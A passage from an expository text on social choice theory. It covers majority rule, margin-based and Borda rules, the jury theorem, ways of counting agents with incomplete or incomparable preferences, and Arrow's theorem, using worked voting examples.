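May thought his result also covered choices among more than two outcomes, because a group can compare them two at a time. Arrow objected, in a passage that Hansen quotes, that this works only if the collective preferences are transitive. If a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, the group can't use the three results to decide what to choose. Arrow also pointed out that with more than two outcomes many rules satisfy May's conditions. Two examples are plurality voting, where the outcome with the most first places wins, and the Borda count, which can give an outcome one point for every outcome below it in each voter's ranking.

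Pairwise comparison does give a clear answer when there is a Condorcet winner, an outcome that beats every other in a majority comparison. Dasgupta and Maskin (2008), in *On the Robustness of Majority Rule*, show how other rules can miss it, with 100 voters and four candidates:

| Place | 47 voters | 49 voters | 4 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | x | y | w |
| Second | y | z | x |
| Third | z | x | y |
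| Fourth | w | w | z |

Candidate x beats both y and z by 51 to 49, and w by 96 to 4, so x is the Condorcet winner. But y wins under plurality voting, with 49 first places to 47 for x, and under the Borda count, with 245 points to 198. x would win the plurality vote with 51 first places if w withdrew, and the Borda count by 147 to 145 if z withdrew instead. Every voter prefers y to z, so whether x or y wins the Borda count depends on whether a candidate whom y Pareto dominates is running.

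Majority comparison satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) because the result between x and y depends only on how voters compare those two. Dasgupta and Maskin use a form of IIA due to John Nash, under which a winning outcome must still win after the group removes some of the others. They combine it with anonymity, neutrality, the Pareto principle and decisiveness, which requires a single winner except in knife-edge cases such as an exact tie.

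No rule satisfies all five conditions for every possible profile with three or more outcomes. Dasgupta and Maskin therefore asked on which domains a rule satisfies them, a domain being a set of rankings that voters might have. Their theorem has two halves:

- If any rule satisfies the five conditions on a domain, majority rule does too.
- If a rule ever disagrees with majority rule on a domain where majority rule satisfies the conditions, there is some domain where majority rule satisfies them and the other rule doesn't.

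The proof of the first half starts from the fact that majority rule can fail only on decisiveness, and only if the domain contains three rankings that form a cycle, such as x ≻ y ≻ z, y ≻ z ≻ x and z ≻ x ≻ y. Suppose some other rule satisfied all five conditions on such a domain. We split the voters into many equal groups and first assume that a group standing alone against all the others loses. We give the first group the first ranking, the second group the second, and everyone else the third. Then x can't win, since only the first group prefers it to z, and y can't win, since only the second group prefers it to x. So z wins, and by IIA it also beats y in a direct contest, although two groups prefer y. Two groups therefore also lose against the rest. Repeating the step with three groups, then four, and so on, we find that all the groups but one lose to the remaining group, which contradicts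 the assumption that a lone group loses. A similar argument rules out a lone group winning.

Cycles are less of a threat if voters' rankings have something in common. The rankings that form a cycle can't all occur if voters judge candidates by their distance on a left–right scale, or if nobody puts a certain candidate in the middle. Dasgupta and Maskin cite the French presidential election of 2002, in which polls suggested that nearly everyone ranked Jean-Marie Le Pen either first or last among the three main candidates. Any three candidates can be ranked in six ways, and majority rule avoids cycles if only two of these rankings are absent, one from each possible cycle. The Borda count needs four to be absent to satisfy IIA.

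The theorem is a strong argument for majority rule only if one accepts all five conditions. Without IIA, plurality voting and the Borda count do at least as well, since they satisfy the other four on every domain. Without neutrality, the most robust rule is unanimity with an order of precedence, under which the earlier of two outcomes in a fixed order wins unless everybody prefers the later one. With the status quo first in the order, this is close to Wicksell's rule. So the theorem doesn't refute the view that the existing arrangement deserves protection. *Strategy-Proofness, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, and Majority Rule* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2020) later added the condition that no voter or coalition can gain by misreporting preferences. With this addition, majority rule is the only rule that satisfies the conditions on any domain where some rule does.

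Holliday and Pacuit reach a similar result for three outcomes without IIA. They add two main conditions to May's. An extra voter who ranks an outcome first must not make it lose, and an outcome that would win without a newcomer, and that beats the newcomer head to head, must still win if the newcomer enters and loses. With two further technical conditions, the rule must choose the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Holliday and Pacuit list Burlington's 2009 mayoral election and Alaska's 2022 special congressional primary as real cases of spoilers under instant runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and passes those votes to the voters' next choices.

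### Rules that depend only on margins

The margin of x over y is the number of agents who prefer x minus the number who prefer y. A margin-based rule gives the same result for any two profiles with the same margins. This sounds like a matter of bookkeeping, but Ding, Holliday and Pacuit (2025), in *Characterizations of voting rules based on majority margins*, derived it from two conditions about fairness:

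- **Preferential Equality:** if two voters both rank x immediately above y, the result is the same whichever of them switches to ranking y immediately above x.
- **Neutral Reversal:** adding two voters with exactly opposite rankings doesn't change the result.

When every voter submits a complete ranking, a rule is margin-based if and only if it satisfies both.

Instant runoff voting can elect a candidate even when a majority of voters prefer a particular rival. In an example from the paper, 37% of voters rank a Democrat first, a moderate Republican second and a more extreme Republican third. Another 3% rank the Democrat first, the extreme Republican second and the moderate third. A further 32% rank the extreme Republican first and the moderate second, and 28% rank the moderate first and the extreme Republican second. The moderate has the fewest first-place votes and is eliminated. Those votes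 go to the extreme Republican, who beats the Democrat 60% to 40%, even though 65% of all voters prefer the moderate to the extreme Republican.

If the 3% of Democratic voters move the moderate above the extreme Republican, nothing changes. If the same number of voters from the extreme Republican's camp make that switch instead, the extreme Republican drops out first and the moderate wins. Before either switch, the moderate already led both head-to-head contests, by 65% to 35% against the extreme Republican and by 60% to 40% against the Democrat.

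Ding and colleagues looked for such unequal pairs of groups in two datasets of real political elections. They found them in at least 9% of the usable contests without a majority first choice in one dataset, and at least 17% in the other.

Margin-based rules satisfy both conditions because margins stay the same when two voters swap roles or when a pair of voters with opposite rankings is added or removed. For the converse, the proof starts with two profiles that have equal margins and adds pairs of opposite voters to each. It then makes matching switches, in which one voter moves x above y and another moves y above x, and removes any opposite pairs that result. These steps don't change the rule's result, and they can turn both profiles into the same standard profile, so the rule must give the same result for both original profiles.

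One can reject either condition. A rule that chooses all Pareto optimal outcomes violates Neutral Reversal, because adding two voters with opposite rankings ends any existing unanimity. Ding and colleagues also concede that two opposite rankings might reasonably count in favour of the outcome in the middle of both. Preferential Equality is less compelling if we know, for instance, that voters care more about the difference between first and second place than between second and third.

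Even with both conditions, the theorem leaves open how to use the margins. With m complete rankings of n outcomes, the Borda score of x is

((n − 1)m + the sum of x's margins over the other outcomes) / 2.

The Borda count is therefore margin-based as well. In Dasgupta and Maskin's election, x has margins of 2, 2 and 92, while y has margins of −2, 100 and 92. Under majority comparison x wins because all its margins are positive, whereas under the Borda count y wins because its margins add up to 190 and x's to 96. Preferring majority comparison requires a further reason, such as IIA.

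### The chance of getting one's way

Rae, who criticised unanimity for protecting the status quo, also argued for majority rule without relying on conditions like May's. In *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, Taylor (1969) proved Rae's result that simple majority gives members the best chance of seeing decisions go their way.

Suppose k of m agents prefer β and the rest prefer α. If β wins, an agent drawn at random gets her preferred outcome with probability k/m; if α wins, the probability is (m − k)/m. Choosing the outcome with more supporters gives the higher probability in every profile, and therefore on average. For example, suppose there are eleven agents, each equally likely to prefer either outcome, independently of the others. Under majority rule, an agent gets her preferred outcome about 62% of the time. If α is the status quo and only a unanimous vote can replace it, the figure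 is barely over 50%.

This makes majority rule attractive to someone who doesn't yet know which side she will be on, provided she expects to be in the minority no more often than anyone else and minds getting an unwanted change as much as missing one she wanted. If six of the eleven members always vote together against the other five, the average is still as high as possible, at six in eleven, but the five never get their way. A member who expects to be in a permanent minority would have good reason to want a veto.

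### The chance of being right

Sometimes a group votes on a question that has a correct answer, such as which of two apartments has the sounder roof. Condorcet's jury theorem applies to such votes when the number of voters is odd, which avoids ties, and each voter has the same probability p > 1/2 of being right, independently of the others. A majority is then more likely to be right than a single voter, and its probability of being right approaches 1 as the group grows.

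If p is 0.6, a majority vote among three voters is right about 65% of the time, among eleven about 75%, and among 101 about 98%. Requiring unanimity would be of little use here, because eleven voters would almost always fail to reach a verdict. They all agree on the right answer in fewer than four votes out of a thousand. But if p is 0.4, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right, and with eleven voters it is right only about 25% of the time.

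Independence is the assumption that fails most often. If all eleven voters repeat what one surveyor told them, they are no more reliable than the surveyor. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in *Jury Theorems* that independence and competence are in tension. For example, suppose the evidence is good in 80% of cases and misleading in the rest, and each voter is right with probability 0.7 when it is good but only 0.2 when it is misleading. Overall, each voter is right 60% of the time, as before. But the votes are now independent only given the quality of the evidence, and when the evidence is misleading, each voter does worse than a coin toss. A majority of eleven voters is right about 74% of the time, and no group, however large, does better than 80%.

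This fits Dietrich and Spiekermann's (2012) theorem, which shows from weaker assumptions that large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups. So it is still plausible that more voters help, but not that huge electorates are almost certain to be right.

A more basic limit is that the jury theorem applies only when votes are judgments about a fact. If two friends prefer apartment a for its balcony and the third prefers b for its kitchen, there is no fact for the majority to be right about.

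### Mild majorities and strong minorities

Suppose 100 households vote on whether to move a night bus to a different street. The move would save 51 of them a short walk, which each values at 1 euro a week. The other 49 live on the new route and would each pay 10 euros a week to avoid losing sleep. The move majority dominates the current route by 51 votes to 49, although its total benefit is worth 51 euros a week and its total harm 490.

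One reply is that a profile doesn't record how strongly each person prefers one option to another, so a rule can't use that information. The information is also hard to collect. Maskin (2024) notes in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* that we can check a person's claimed ranking by offering her a choice, but no similar experiment reveals the strength of her preferences. If a rule counted declared strength, people would have a reason to exaggerate even with only two options.

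This is a good reason for leaving strength of feeling out of the data, but it doesn't justify majority rule. We can't assume that all households care equally just because we don't know how much each one cares. The lack of information could just as well support unanimity, whose defenders refuse to weigh one person's gain against another's loss because they don't know how to compare them.

A better defence assumes that we have no reason to think either side feels more strongly. Each supporter of either route then has the same expected stake, so the larger side has the larger expected total. Schmitz and Tröger (2010), in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, studied when this holds for agents who don't yet know which of two outcomes they will prefer, or how strongly. They compared rules that treat agents alike and give nobody a reason to misreport their preferences. Majority rule often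 gave the agents the highest expected utility, but in some cases where their preferences were correlated, another rule was better for everyone. The defence fails for the bus, because night buses are noisy and we can guess which households care more.

With three or more outcomes, rankings may hint at how strong voters' preferences are. Suppose 45 voters rank x ≻ z ≻ y and 55 rank y ≻ x ≻ z. The majority prefers y to x, but x beats y in the Borda count by 145 points to 110. If the 45 instead rank x ≻ y ≻ z, y wins by 155 to 145, although nobody has changed her mind about x and y. Such a reversal violates IIA, but Maskin thinks it can be reasonable, because the 45 voters probably prefer x to y more strongly when they rank z between them. Whatever values a voter gives the three outcomes, the gap between her first and third choices is larger than the gap between adjacent choices.

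Maskin therefore proposes a weaker independence condition, which lets the comparison of x and y also depend on how many outcomes each voter ranks between them. Only the Borda count satisfies this condition together with May's conditions and a few milder ones. Maskin's proof assumes a continuum of voters, and Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extended the result to finite groups. Maskin has therefore contributed to theorems that favour two rival rules, and the theorems differ mainly in how much independence they require.

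But the hint is easy to fake. If the 45 voters really rank x ≻ y ≻ z, they can make x win by pretending to prefer z to y. Their ballots are then identical to those of voters with a strong preference for x.

The bus vote has no third option to rank, so the ballots are the same whether the noise keeps the 49 households awake or hardly bothers them. Compensation could still protect them, as with the factory's smoke, but under majority rule they would have to pay for quiet they already had. If each of the 49 pays 2 euros a week to keep the bus away, the other 51 receive about 1.92 euros each, more than the shorter walk is worth to them.

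## How to count an agent who cannot compare the two outcomes

In the bus vote, every household preferred one route to the other. Suppose nine households vote instead. Four want to move the bus, two want to keep it where it is, and three find the routes incomparable because they can't weigh a shorter walk against noisier nights. The move has more supporters than opponents, but fewer than half of the households support it. Whether it wins depends on how we count the three that can't compare the routes.

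### Majority, margin and max

Let β be the move and α the present route, with the sets S(β), S(α) and S(⋈) defined as before. There are three rules to choose from:

- **Majority dominance** counts incomparability against β: |S(β)| > |S(α)| + |S(⋈)|.
- **Margin dominance** ignores incomparability: |S(β)| > |S(α)|.
- **Max dominance** treats the agents who cannot compare the pair as a separate camp, which β's supporters must also outnumber: |S(β)| > max(|S(α)|, |S(⋈)|).

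If every agent has a ranking, S(⋈) is empty and the three rules agree.

Majority dominance requires most of the group to prefer β. A household that can't compare the routes doesn't prefer β, so it counts the same as an opponent. The idea behind margin dominance is that such a household has taken no side, and that the result should depend only on those that have. Rossi and colleagues proposed max dominance as a weaker test than a majority. In a later paper, Lukasiewicz and Malizia liken it to a relative majority. The supporters only have to be the largest of the three groups, just as a candidate can win a plurality vote with less than half of the votes.

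| For β | Against β | Incomparable | Majority dominance | Max dominance | Margin dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | no | no | yes |

Majority dominance implies max dominance, because supporters who outnumber the other two groups combined also outnumber each of them separately. Max dominance implies margin dominance, because the supporters then outnumber the opponents. The votes with four and three supporters show that neither implication holds in reverse. Majority dominance requires more than half of the group as supporters, and max dominance requires more than a third. A single supporter is enough for margin dominance if there are no opponents.

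The choice of rule also affects which outcomes are optimal. In an example from Lukasiewicz and Malizia, Alice and Chuck prefer meat with red wine to fish with white, Bob prefers the fish menu, and Deborah can't compare the two. Alice and Chuck don't outnumber Bob and Deborah together, so the fish menu is still majority optimal. But they outnumber Bob alone and Deborah alone, so the meat menu max dominates the fish menu. It also max dominates every other menu, so it is the max optimum.

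Rossi and colleagues' majority rule leaves indifferent agents out of the count but includes those who report incomparability. The move would win by four to two if the three remaining households were indifferent between the routes, but it doesn't win because they find the routes incomparable. The distinction is defensible because an indifferent household has compared the routes and would accept either, so it can leave the decision to the others, whereas a household that can't compare them hasn't accepted either one. But the distinction is useful only if the ballots record which households are indifferent and which can't compare the routes.

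### A weakness of max dominance

In the vote with four supporters, two opponents and three households that can't compare the routes, β max dominates α. Suppose one of the opponents decides that it can't compare the routes either. This weakens the opposition to β, leaving only one opponent, but it also stops β from max dominating α, because β's four supporters don't outnumber the four households that now can't compare the routes.

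In *Incompleteness and Incomparability in Preference Aggregation*, Pini, Rossi and colleagues count it as an improvement for an outcome when an agent who opposed it now finds it incomparable with the alternative. They call a rule monotonic if an improvement in one agent's view never makes the outcome do worse. Max dominance fails this test but passes a narrower one that Rossi and colleagues used in 2004, which considers only agents who switch to outright support.

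This may happen because max dominance amounts to a plurality vote on three verdicts: β is better, α is better, or the group should leave the pair unordered. The household that changed its mind moved its vote from the weakest rival of "β is better" to the strongest. Counting votes this way makes sense only if agents who can't compare two outcomes want the group to withhold judgment too, which they may not. Max dominance is also harder to compute than majority dominance when outcomes combine many features.

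### When only the margin counts

The case for margin dominance has a more formal version. Voting theorists usually assume that a voter who leaves some candidates off her ballot likes them less than those she ranked, and is indifferent among them. In an appendix, Ding and colleagues consider a different reading, available on some voting websites, in which an unranked candidate is incomparable with all the others. A ballot that names one candidate out of five supports that candidate against the other four on the usual reading, but on this one it contains no comparisons and is equivalent to a blank ballot.

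Take ballots of this kind, and a voting rule that uses only the head-to-head counts, meaning how many voters prefer x to y, how many prefer y to x, and how many are indifferent or unable to compare them. Ding and colleagues prove that the rule depends only on the margins if and only if it satisfies two conditions:

- **Neutral Blankness:** adding a voter who makes no comparisons doesn't change the result.
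- **Nonlinear Neutral Reversal:** Neutral Reversal, under which two exactly opposite ballots cancel out, also holds for incomplete ballots.

A rule that depends only on margins satisfies both conditions, since neither addition changes a margin. For the converse, suppose two profiles have the same margins. If n more voters prefer x to y in one profile than in the other, then n more must also prefer y to x, because the margins are equal. We add n pairs of voters to the other profile, where the two voters in each pair compare only x and y and disagree about them. After doing this for every pair of candidates, we add blank ballots to the smaller profile until both have the same number of voters. All the head-to-head counts now match, so the rule gives the same result for both profiles. Neither kind of addition changes the result, so the rule also gives the same result for the two original profiles.

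Majority dominance violates Neutral Blankness. If five households support the move and four oppose it, β majority dominates α, but it no longer does once a tenth household that can't compare the routes joins. Max dominance violates both conditions. In the vote with three supporters, two opponents and four households that can't compare the routes, β doesn't max dominate α. Adding two pairs of households with opposite preferences raises the count to five supporters and four opponents, with four still unable to compare, and β then max dominates α.

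The argument for margin dominance is therefore as strong as the idea that a voter should have no effect on a comparison she doesn't make. This idea seems right when only a few voters can't compare the outcomes. But if one household supports the move, none opposes it and eight can't compare the routes, margin dominance ranks the move first with the support of only one household in nine. The group could also require a minimum number of supporters, but voters who can't compare the outcomes would then count against β again, as they do under majority dominance.

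The treatment of unranked candidates can change who wins on ballots from real elections. The voting rule Minimax elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest. We can measure a defeat by its margin or by the number of votes for the winner. Both measures put defeats in the same order when every voter ranks all the candidates, but they may not when some ballots are incomplete. Ding and colleagues found that the two versions of Minimax choose different winners from the ballots cast in Glasgow's Govan ward in the 2007 council election and in Minneapolis's Ward 2 in the 2021 council election.

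### Unanimity when nobody objects

Groups that require unanimity face the same choice. Pareto dominance, as defined so far, requires every agent to prefer β, so a single agent who can't compare the pair prevents it. A more permissive version requires only one supporter and no opponents:

|S(β)| ≥ 1 and |S(α)| = 0.

We can call this unopposed dominance. Ding and colleagues also define it, and point out that it can't be identified from margins alone, because a margin of two may mean two supporters and no opponents, or four supporters and two opponents.

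The two versions are easy to confuse. In *Aggregating Partially Ordered Preferences*, Pini and colleagues informally describe unanimity as agreement among "all agents expressing their preferences", which sounds like unopposed dominance, but their formal definition requires every agent to have the preference.

Unopposed dominance can form a cycle, as this profile shows:

- Agent 1: a ≻ b, with c incomparable to both.
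- Agent 2: b ≻ c, with a incomparable to both.
- Agent 3: c ≻ a, with b incomparable to both.

One agent prefers a to b and nobody prefers b to a, so a dominates b. Likewise, b dominates c and c dominates a. Each outcome is dominated by another, so none is optimal. Margin dominance gives the same cycle, since each comparison has a margin of one. Under majority dominance and max dominance, all three pairs are unordered, because the two agents who can't compare a pair outnumber the one who can.

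Agent 1 can prefer a to b and still be unable to compare either with c, because incomparability isn't transitive, as the buyer of the apartments showed. Indifference is transitive, so it can't produce this cycle. If agent 1 were indifferent between b and c and between c and a, she would also be indifferent between a and b, but she prefers a.

Hedden warned against stating the strong Pareto principle with "not worse", because an agent who can't compare two outcomes then doesn't prevent one from dominating the other. In Pini and colleagues' 2007 version, such an agent does prevent dominance, but an indifferent agent doesn't.

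### A choice with no Pareto optimal outcome

Unopposed dominance, unlike Pareto dominance, can leave a finite set with no optimal outcome, even when all agents have the same preferences. Kavitha, Matuschke and Schmidt-Kraepelin (2026), in *Condorcet Dimension and Pareto Optimality for Matchings and Beyond*, showed this for matchings, in which each agent receives at most one object and cares only about the object she receives. In their example with three agents and three objects, every agent prefers the same object to the same other object and cannot compare the remaining pairs.

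The objects could be three rooms in a house shared by three friends. One room is small and has a balcony, one is the same size without a balcony, and one is large but noisy. All three friends prefer the small room with the balcony to the one without it, and none of them can compare either small room with the large one. They all prefer any room to none, so an optimal arrangement must give everyone a room.

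Suppose the friends swap rooms. The one in the balcony room takes the large room, the one in the large room takes the plain small room, and the one in the plain small room takes the balcony room. The friend who gets the balcony room is better off, and the other two have no objection because they have moved between rooms they can't compare. The new arrangement therefore dominates the old one. But repeating the swap produces an arrangement that dominates this one for the same reason, and after three swaps the friends are back in their original rooms. Every arrangement allows such a swap, so none is Pareto optimal in this sense.

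Kavitha and colleagues note that preferences of this form can also arise when people fail to notice small differences. Suppose that each friend values the balcony room at 2, the large room at 1 and the plain room at 0, and that nobody notices a difference of 1. With each swap, one friend gains 2 and the other two each lose 1 without noticing. Each swap seems to help one friend and harm nobody, but the total stays the same. People can therefore lose from a change without objecting to it.

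If agents can rank the objects, with ties allowed, a Pareto optimal matching always exists and is easy to find. With incomplete preferences, Kavitha and colleagues proved that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, although checking a given matching remains easy.

Incomplete preferences also make it harder to satisfy majorities. Suppose a group may select several matchings, and each agent judges the selection by her favorite matching in it. With rankings, two matchings are always enough to ensure that no other matching has more supporters than opponents when agents compare it with the selection. With incomplete preferences, the number needed in the worst case grows roughly with the square root of the number of agents. For 200 agents, 20 matchings are always enough.

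These results depend on treating agents who cannot compare two outcomes as indifferent between them, which is common in research on matchings. In a footnote, Kavitha and colleagues mention the alternative of requiring agents who don't strictly gain to judge the new matching equally good. Fewer matchings then dominate others, and more are optimal. All six ways of giving each friend a room in the shared house would be Pareto optimal under this rule. The example therefore shows a defect in unopposed dominance, not that people with incomplete preferences have nothing reasonable to choose.

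### A gap where a comparison should be

Counting incomparability against dominance prevents the cycles that come from having only a few supporters on each pair. It can still leave the group's preferences with a gap:

- Agent 1: a ≻ b, with c incomparable to both.
- Agent 2: a ≻ b ≻ c.
- Agent 3: b ≻ c, with a incomparable to both.

Agents 1 and 2 prefer a to b, and agents 2 and 3 prefer b to c, so outcome a majority-dominates b, and b majority-dominates c. But a doesn't majority-dominate c, because only agent 2 prefers a to c and the other two can't compare them. Under max dominance, a doesn't dominate c either. Margin dominance ranks a above c, because one agent prefers a and none prefers c. This gives a complete ranking.

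It is tempting to close the gap by transitivity and declare a better than c. There is always some support for this, because two majorities of the same group have at least one member in common. Someone who belongs to both prefers a to b and b to c, and therefore a to c. But more agents may hold the opposite view, as in this group of five:

- Agent 1: a ≻ b ≻ c.
- Agents 2 and 3: c ≻ a ≻ b.
- Agents 4 and 5: b ≻ c, with a incomparable to both.

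Three of the five agents prefer a to b and three prefer b to c, so a majority-dominates b and b majority-dominates c. Between a and c, one agent prefers a, two prefer c and two can't compare them, so neither has a majority. If the group ranked a and c by transitivity, it would put a above c although more agents prefer c. Margin dominance produces a cycle, since a beats b by three to nothing, b beats c by three to two, and c beats a by two to one. Majority dominance avoids the cycle only by leaving a and c unranked, and the agents' disagreement remains.

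### Completing the missing comparisons

So far, an unordered pair has meant that the agent has no preference to report. But the agent may have a preference that the organiser of the vote doesn't know, either because the organiser hasn't finished asking or because the agent keeps some answers private. Pini and colleagues (2007) distinguish such unknown relations from incomparability, since the agent may be able to compare the outcomes.

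When comparisons are unknown, we can consider every way of filling them in. Pini and colleagues credit this approach to 2005 work by Kathrin Konczak and Jérôme Lang. An outcome is a **possible winner** if it wins under at least one way of filling them in, and a **necessary winner** if it wins under all of them. Konczak and Lang completed each agent's preferences into a full ranking. Pini and colleagues also allow an unknown comparison to be filled in as a tie or as incomparable.

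For a single pair of outcomes, the approach gives a new justification for majority dominance. An agent who has not ordered α and β might turn out to prefer either. So β beats α by a majority in every completion exactly when more than half of the group already prefers β, which is the definition of majority dominance. β beats α by a majority in some completion exactly when its supporters and the silent agents together make up more than half of the group. In the vote with four supporters, two opponents and three silent households, the move could get four to seven votes, and the present route two to five. Five votes out of nine make a majority, so either route could still win.

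Similarly, β Pareto dominates α in every completion exactly when every agent already prefers β, and in some completion exactly when no agent prefers α. Unopposed dominance therefore identifies the Pareto comparisons that are still possible. It can have cycles because everyone might prefer a to b, everyone might prefer b to c, and everyone might prefer c to a, but these cannot all be true in the same completion.

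We can also fill in the rankings for the group of three, which left a and c unordered. Agent 1 prefers a to b, so her full ranking could be a ≻ b ≻ c, a ≻ c ≻ b or c ≻ a ≻ b. Agent 3 prefers b to c, so his could be a ≻ b ≻ c, b ≻ a ≻ c or b ≻ c ≻ a. Agent 2's ranking is already complete, so there are nine possible completions. In eight of them, at least two agents prefer a to c, and a is the Condorcet winner. In the ninth, agent 1 has c ≻ a ≻ b and agent 3 has b ≻ c ≻ a, and the three rankings form a majority cycle. If the missing comparisons are merely unknown, the group is right to leave a and c unordered, because a majority might still prefer c to a.

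Possible and necessary winners can also be used to decide what to ask the agents next. Once every possible winner is a necessary winner, further questions can't change the result. But it may be hard to tell when this has happened. For single transferable vote, which works much like instant runoff voting when there is one seat to fill, Pini and colleagues proved that deciding whether a given candidate is a possible winner is NP-complete. Even estimating the number of possible winners to within a constant factor is hard.

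Finding all possible and necessary winners is easier for monotonic rules that satisfy IIA and always give a transitive result, such as the paper's version of the Pareto rule. For each pair of outcomes, the organiser needs to try only two cases, one where all agents whose view is unknown prefer the first outcome and one where they all prefer the second. Every other completion gives a result in between. The organiser then needs to ask only about these possible and necessary winners.

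### Weighting agents by how much they compare

Terzopoulou and Endriss, in *Aggregating Incomplete Pairwise Preferences by Weight* (2019), consider agents who cannot compare some outcomes, not just agents whose preferences are partly unknown. In their example, someone prefers the New York Times app to Facebook for news, and Facebook to Gmail for keeping in touch with friends, but can't rank the New York Times app against Gmail because she uses them for different purposes. Their model therefore lets agents report any set of pairwise comparisons without a cycle, even if it isn't transitive.

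Each comparison has a weight w(k) that depends only on the number k of comparisons the agent reports. The rule chooses the collective ranking that agrees with the largest total weight of reported comparisons. Every comparison counts the same if the weights are constant, while weights of 1/k give each agent's comparisons a total weight of 1. Suppose one student ranks three of twenty essays, which gives 3 comparisons, and another ranks all twenty, which gives 190. With weights of 1/k, each of the first student's comparisons counts about 63 times as much as each of the second's.

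Terzopoulou and Endriss derive each system of weights from a condition on the rule. One condition, a cautious form of majority rule, requires the group to follow the larger side on x and y if no agent compares either with a third outcome. Only constant weights satisfy this condition. Suppose n agents with long lists of comparisons prefer x to y, and n + 1 agents with short lists prefer y to x. If a comparison from a long list weighed more than one from a short list, the smaller side would win for large enough n. Swapping the lists shows that it can't weigh less either.

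The other condition, splitting, concerns agents who care about different pairs and make a pact to report one another's comparisons. If k agents each report one comparison, and the k comparisons are different and compatible, the result should stay the same when every agent reports all k. Before the pact, each comparison has weight w(1). Afterwards, k agents report it with weight w(k) each, so its total weight is k × w(k). The weight stays the same only if w(k) = w(1)/k. This condition removes the incentive to form such pacts, but no weights satisfy both it and the majority condition. If it also covers agents whose lists differ in length, no weights satisfy it at all.

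Constant weights are close to margin dominance, because an agent who doesn't compare a pair adds nothing to either side. Weights of 1/k differ from it more. Suppose the four supporters of the bus move each rank five possible routes, which takes ten comparisons, while the two opponents compare only the proposed route with the present one. On this pair, the supporters then have a total weight of 0.4 and the opponents have 2. The result for two routes can therefore depend on how many other routes people have ranked, contrary to IIA. This may suit a survey in which people answer only the questions they care about, but it suits the bus vote less well because the supporters lose influence by ranking more routes.

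### Why the agent is silent

To choose between these rules, a group has to know why an agent left a pair unordered. If her answer is missing, majority dominance shows what is certain without it, and the group should try to get the answer. If it can't, margin dominance gives a reasonable guess. Suppose each silent household is equally likely to prefer either route, independently of the others. With four supporters, two opponents and three silent households, the move needs one more vote for a majority and has a 7 in 8 chance of getting it. With three supporters, two opponents and four silent households, it needs two more votes, and the chance is 11 in 16. The guess is worse if silence is related to preference, for instance if people who work nights are harder to reach and more likely to mind the noise.

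An agent may also be unwilling to answer. If she has a preference but keeps it private, her answer is missing, and the possible completions still describe what the group doesn't know. But if she stays silent because she thinks the matter is none of her business, she means to leave the decision to the others. Margin dominance allows this, whereas majority dominance would count her silence against whichever side is ahead.

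The hardest case is an agent who has thought about both outcomes and doesn't find either one better or the two equally good. Filling in an answer for her would invent a preference she doesn't have. As the room swaps show, Pareto dominance should then require more than her lack of objection. For majority comparisons, how to count her depends on what the group is doing. If it wants to state which outcome most members think better, she isn't one of those members, so majority dominance counts her correctly. If it has to pick one of the two outcomes now, neither choice would go against a preference of hers, so the group can use margin dominance, which leaves the decision to the others.

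That last argument holds for a single choice but not for a series of them. The buyer who can't compare the apartments doesn't object to exchanging the small one at a discount for the large one, or to exchanging the large one for the small one at full price. After both exchanges she has the small apartment she started with but has paid 1,000 euros more for it. A group that uses margin dominance repeatedly can lead its members through such exchanges, so it should also compare the final outcome with the original one.

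A group can make these distinctions only if the answers it collects record them. In Pini and colleagues' 2007 model, an agent can say that she prefers one outcome, prefers the other, finds them equal or finds them incomparable, and the organiser can also mark the answer as unknown. If a ballot only lets voters rank outcomes or leave them blank, a blank can mean several of these things, and whoever counts the votes has to decide what the voters meant.

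## Whether the collective relation must be transitive and complete

The group of five agents left a and c unordered, although one majority preferred a to b and another preferred b to c. Whether that is a fault depends on what we require of a collective relation. A complete relation ≽ ("at least as good as") allows ties but no unordered pairs, for a group as for an agent. Arrow required the collective relation to be both complete and transitive, and his theorem shows how much a group must give up to meet both requirements.

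### Arrow's theorem

Suppose there are at least three outcomes and a finite number of agents, at least two, and that each agent has a complete and transitive order, possibly with ties. A rule assigns a collective relation to every possible profile of such orders. Arrow's theorem concerns rules that satisfy the weak Pareto principle, under which the group prefers β to α whenever every agent does, and a second condition:

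- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA):** if every agent compares α and β in the same way in two profiles, the group also compares them in the same way in both.

For example, if the three friends rank apartment a above apartment b, under IIA they cannot reverse this ranking merely because one of them now likes the house less.

A **dictator** is an agent whose strict preferences the group always shares, whatever the others prefer. Arrow's theorem states that if a rule satisfies the weak Pareto principle and IIA, and its collective relation is always complete and transitive, then it has a dictator.

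This is the version Arrow published in 1963. Holliday and Kelley (2020), in *A note on Murakami's theorems and incomplete social choice*, recall that Arrow's 1951 version had two other conditions in place of the Pareto principle. For any two outcomes, some profile had to put the first above the second in the collective order, and if agents came to like an outcome more, that could not lower it in the collective order.

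Majority dominance satisfies IIA and the weak Pareto principle, and with three or more agents it has no dictator, so it can't always be complete and transitive. Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, prove that for any rule that meets all of Arrow's requirements except transitivity, there is a profile for which the rule's comparisons form a cycle through every available outcome, though some steps of the cycle may be ties.

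One way to avoid Arrow's result is to drop IIA, as the Borda count and other scoring rules do. In *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions*, Gibbard (2014) attributes the result chiefly to combining independence with "fixity", the requirement that the group choose according to a preference relation that stays the same whatever options are available. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) gives a similar diagnosis and treats weakening either assumption as a possible solution. The other way is to keep IIA and weaken the requirements on the collective relation.

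### What a weaker relation allows

The philosopher Frederic Schick questioned whether a group's indifference has to be transitive. One reason for doubt is that a drinker who cannot taste one more grain of sugar may be indifferent to each added grain but not to a whole spoonful. If we follow Schick, the collective relation must still be complete, but it need only be quasi-transitive, meaning that its strict part is transitive.

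Gibbard worked out the consequences in the academic year 1969–70, in a paper that stayed unpublished for over forty years. As Gibbard (2014) reports in *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma*, the remaining conditions lead to a "liberum veto oligarchy", a name that recalls the right of any single member of the old Polish parliament to block its decisions. An **oligarchy** is a set G of agents with two powers:

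- G is decisive, meaning that whenever all its members prefer α to β, so does the group.
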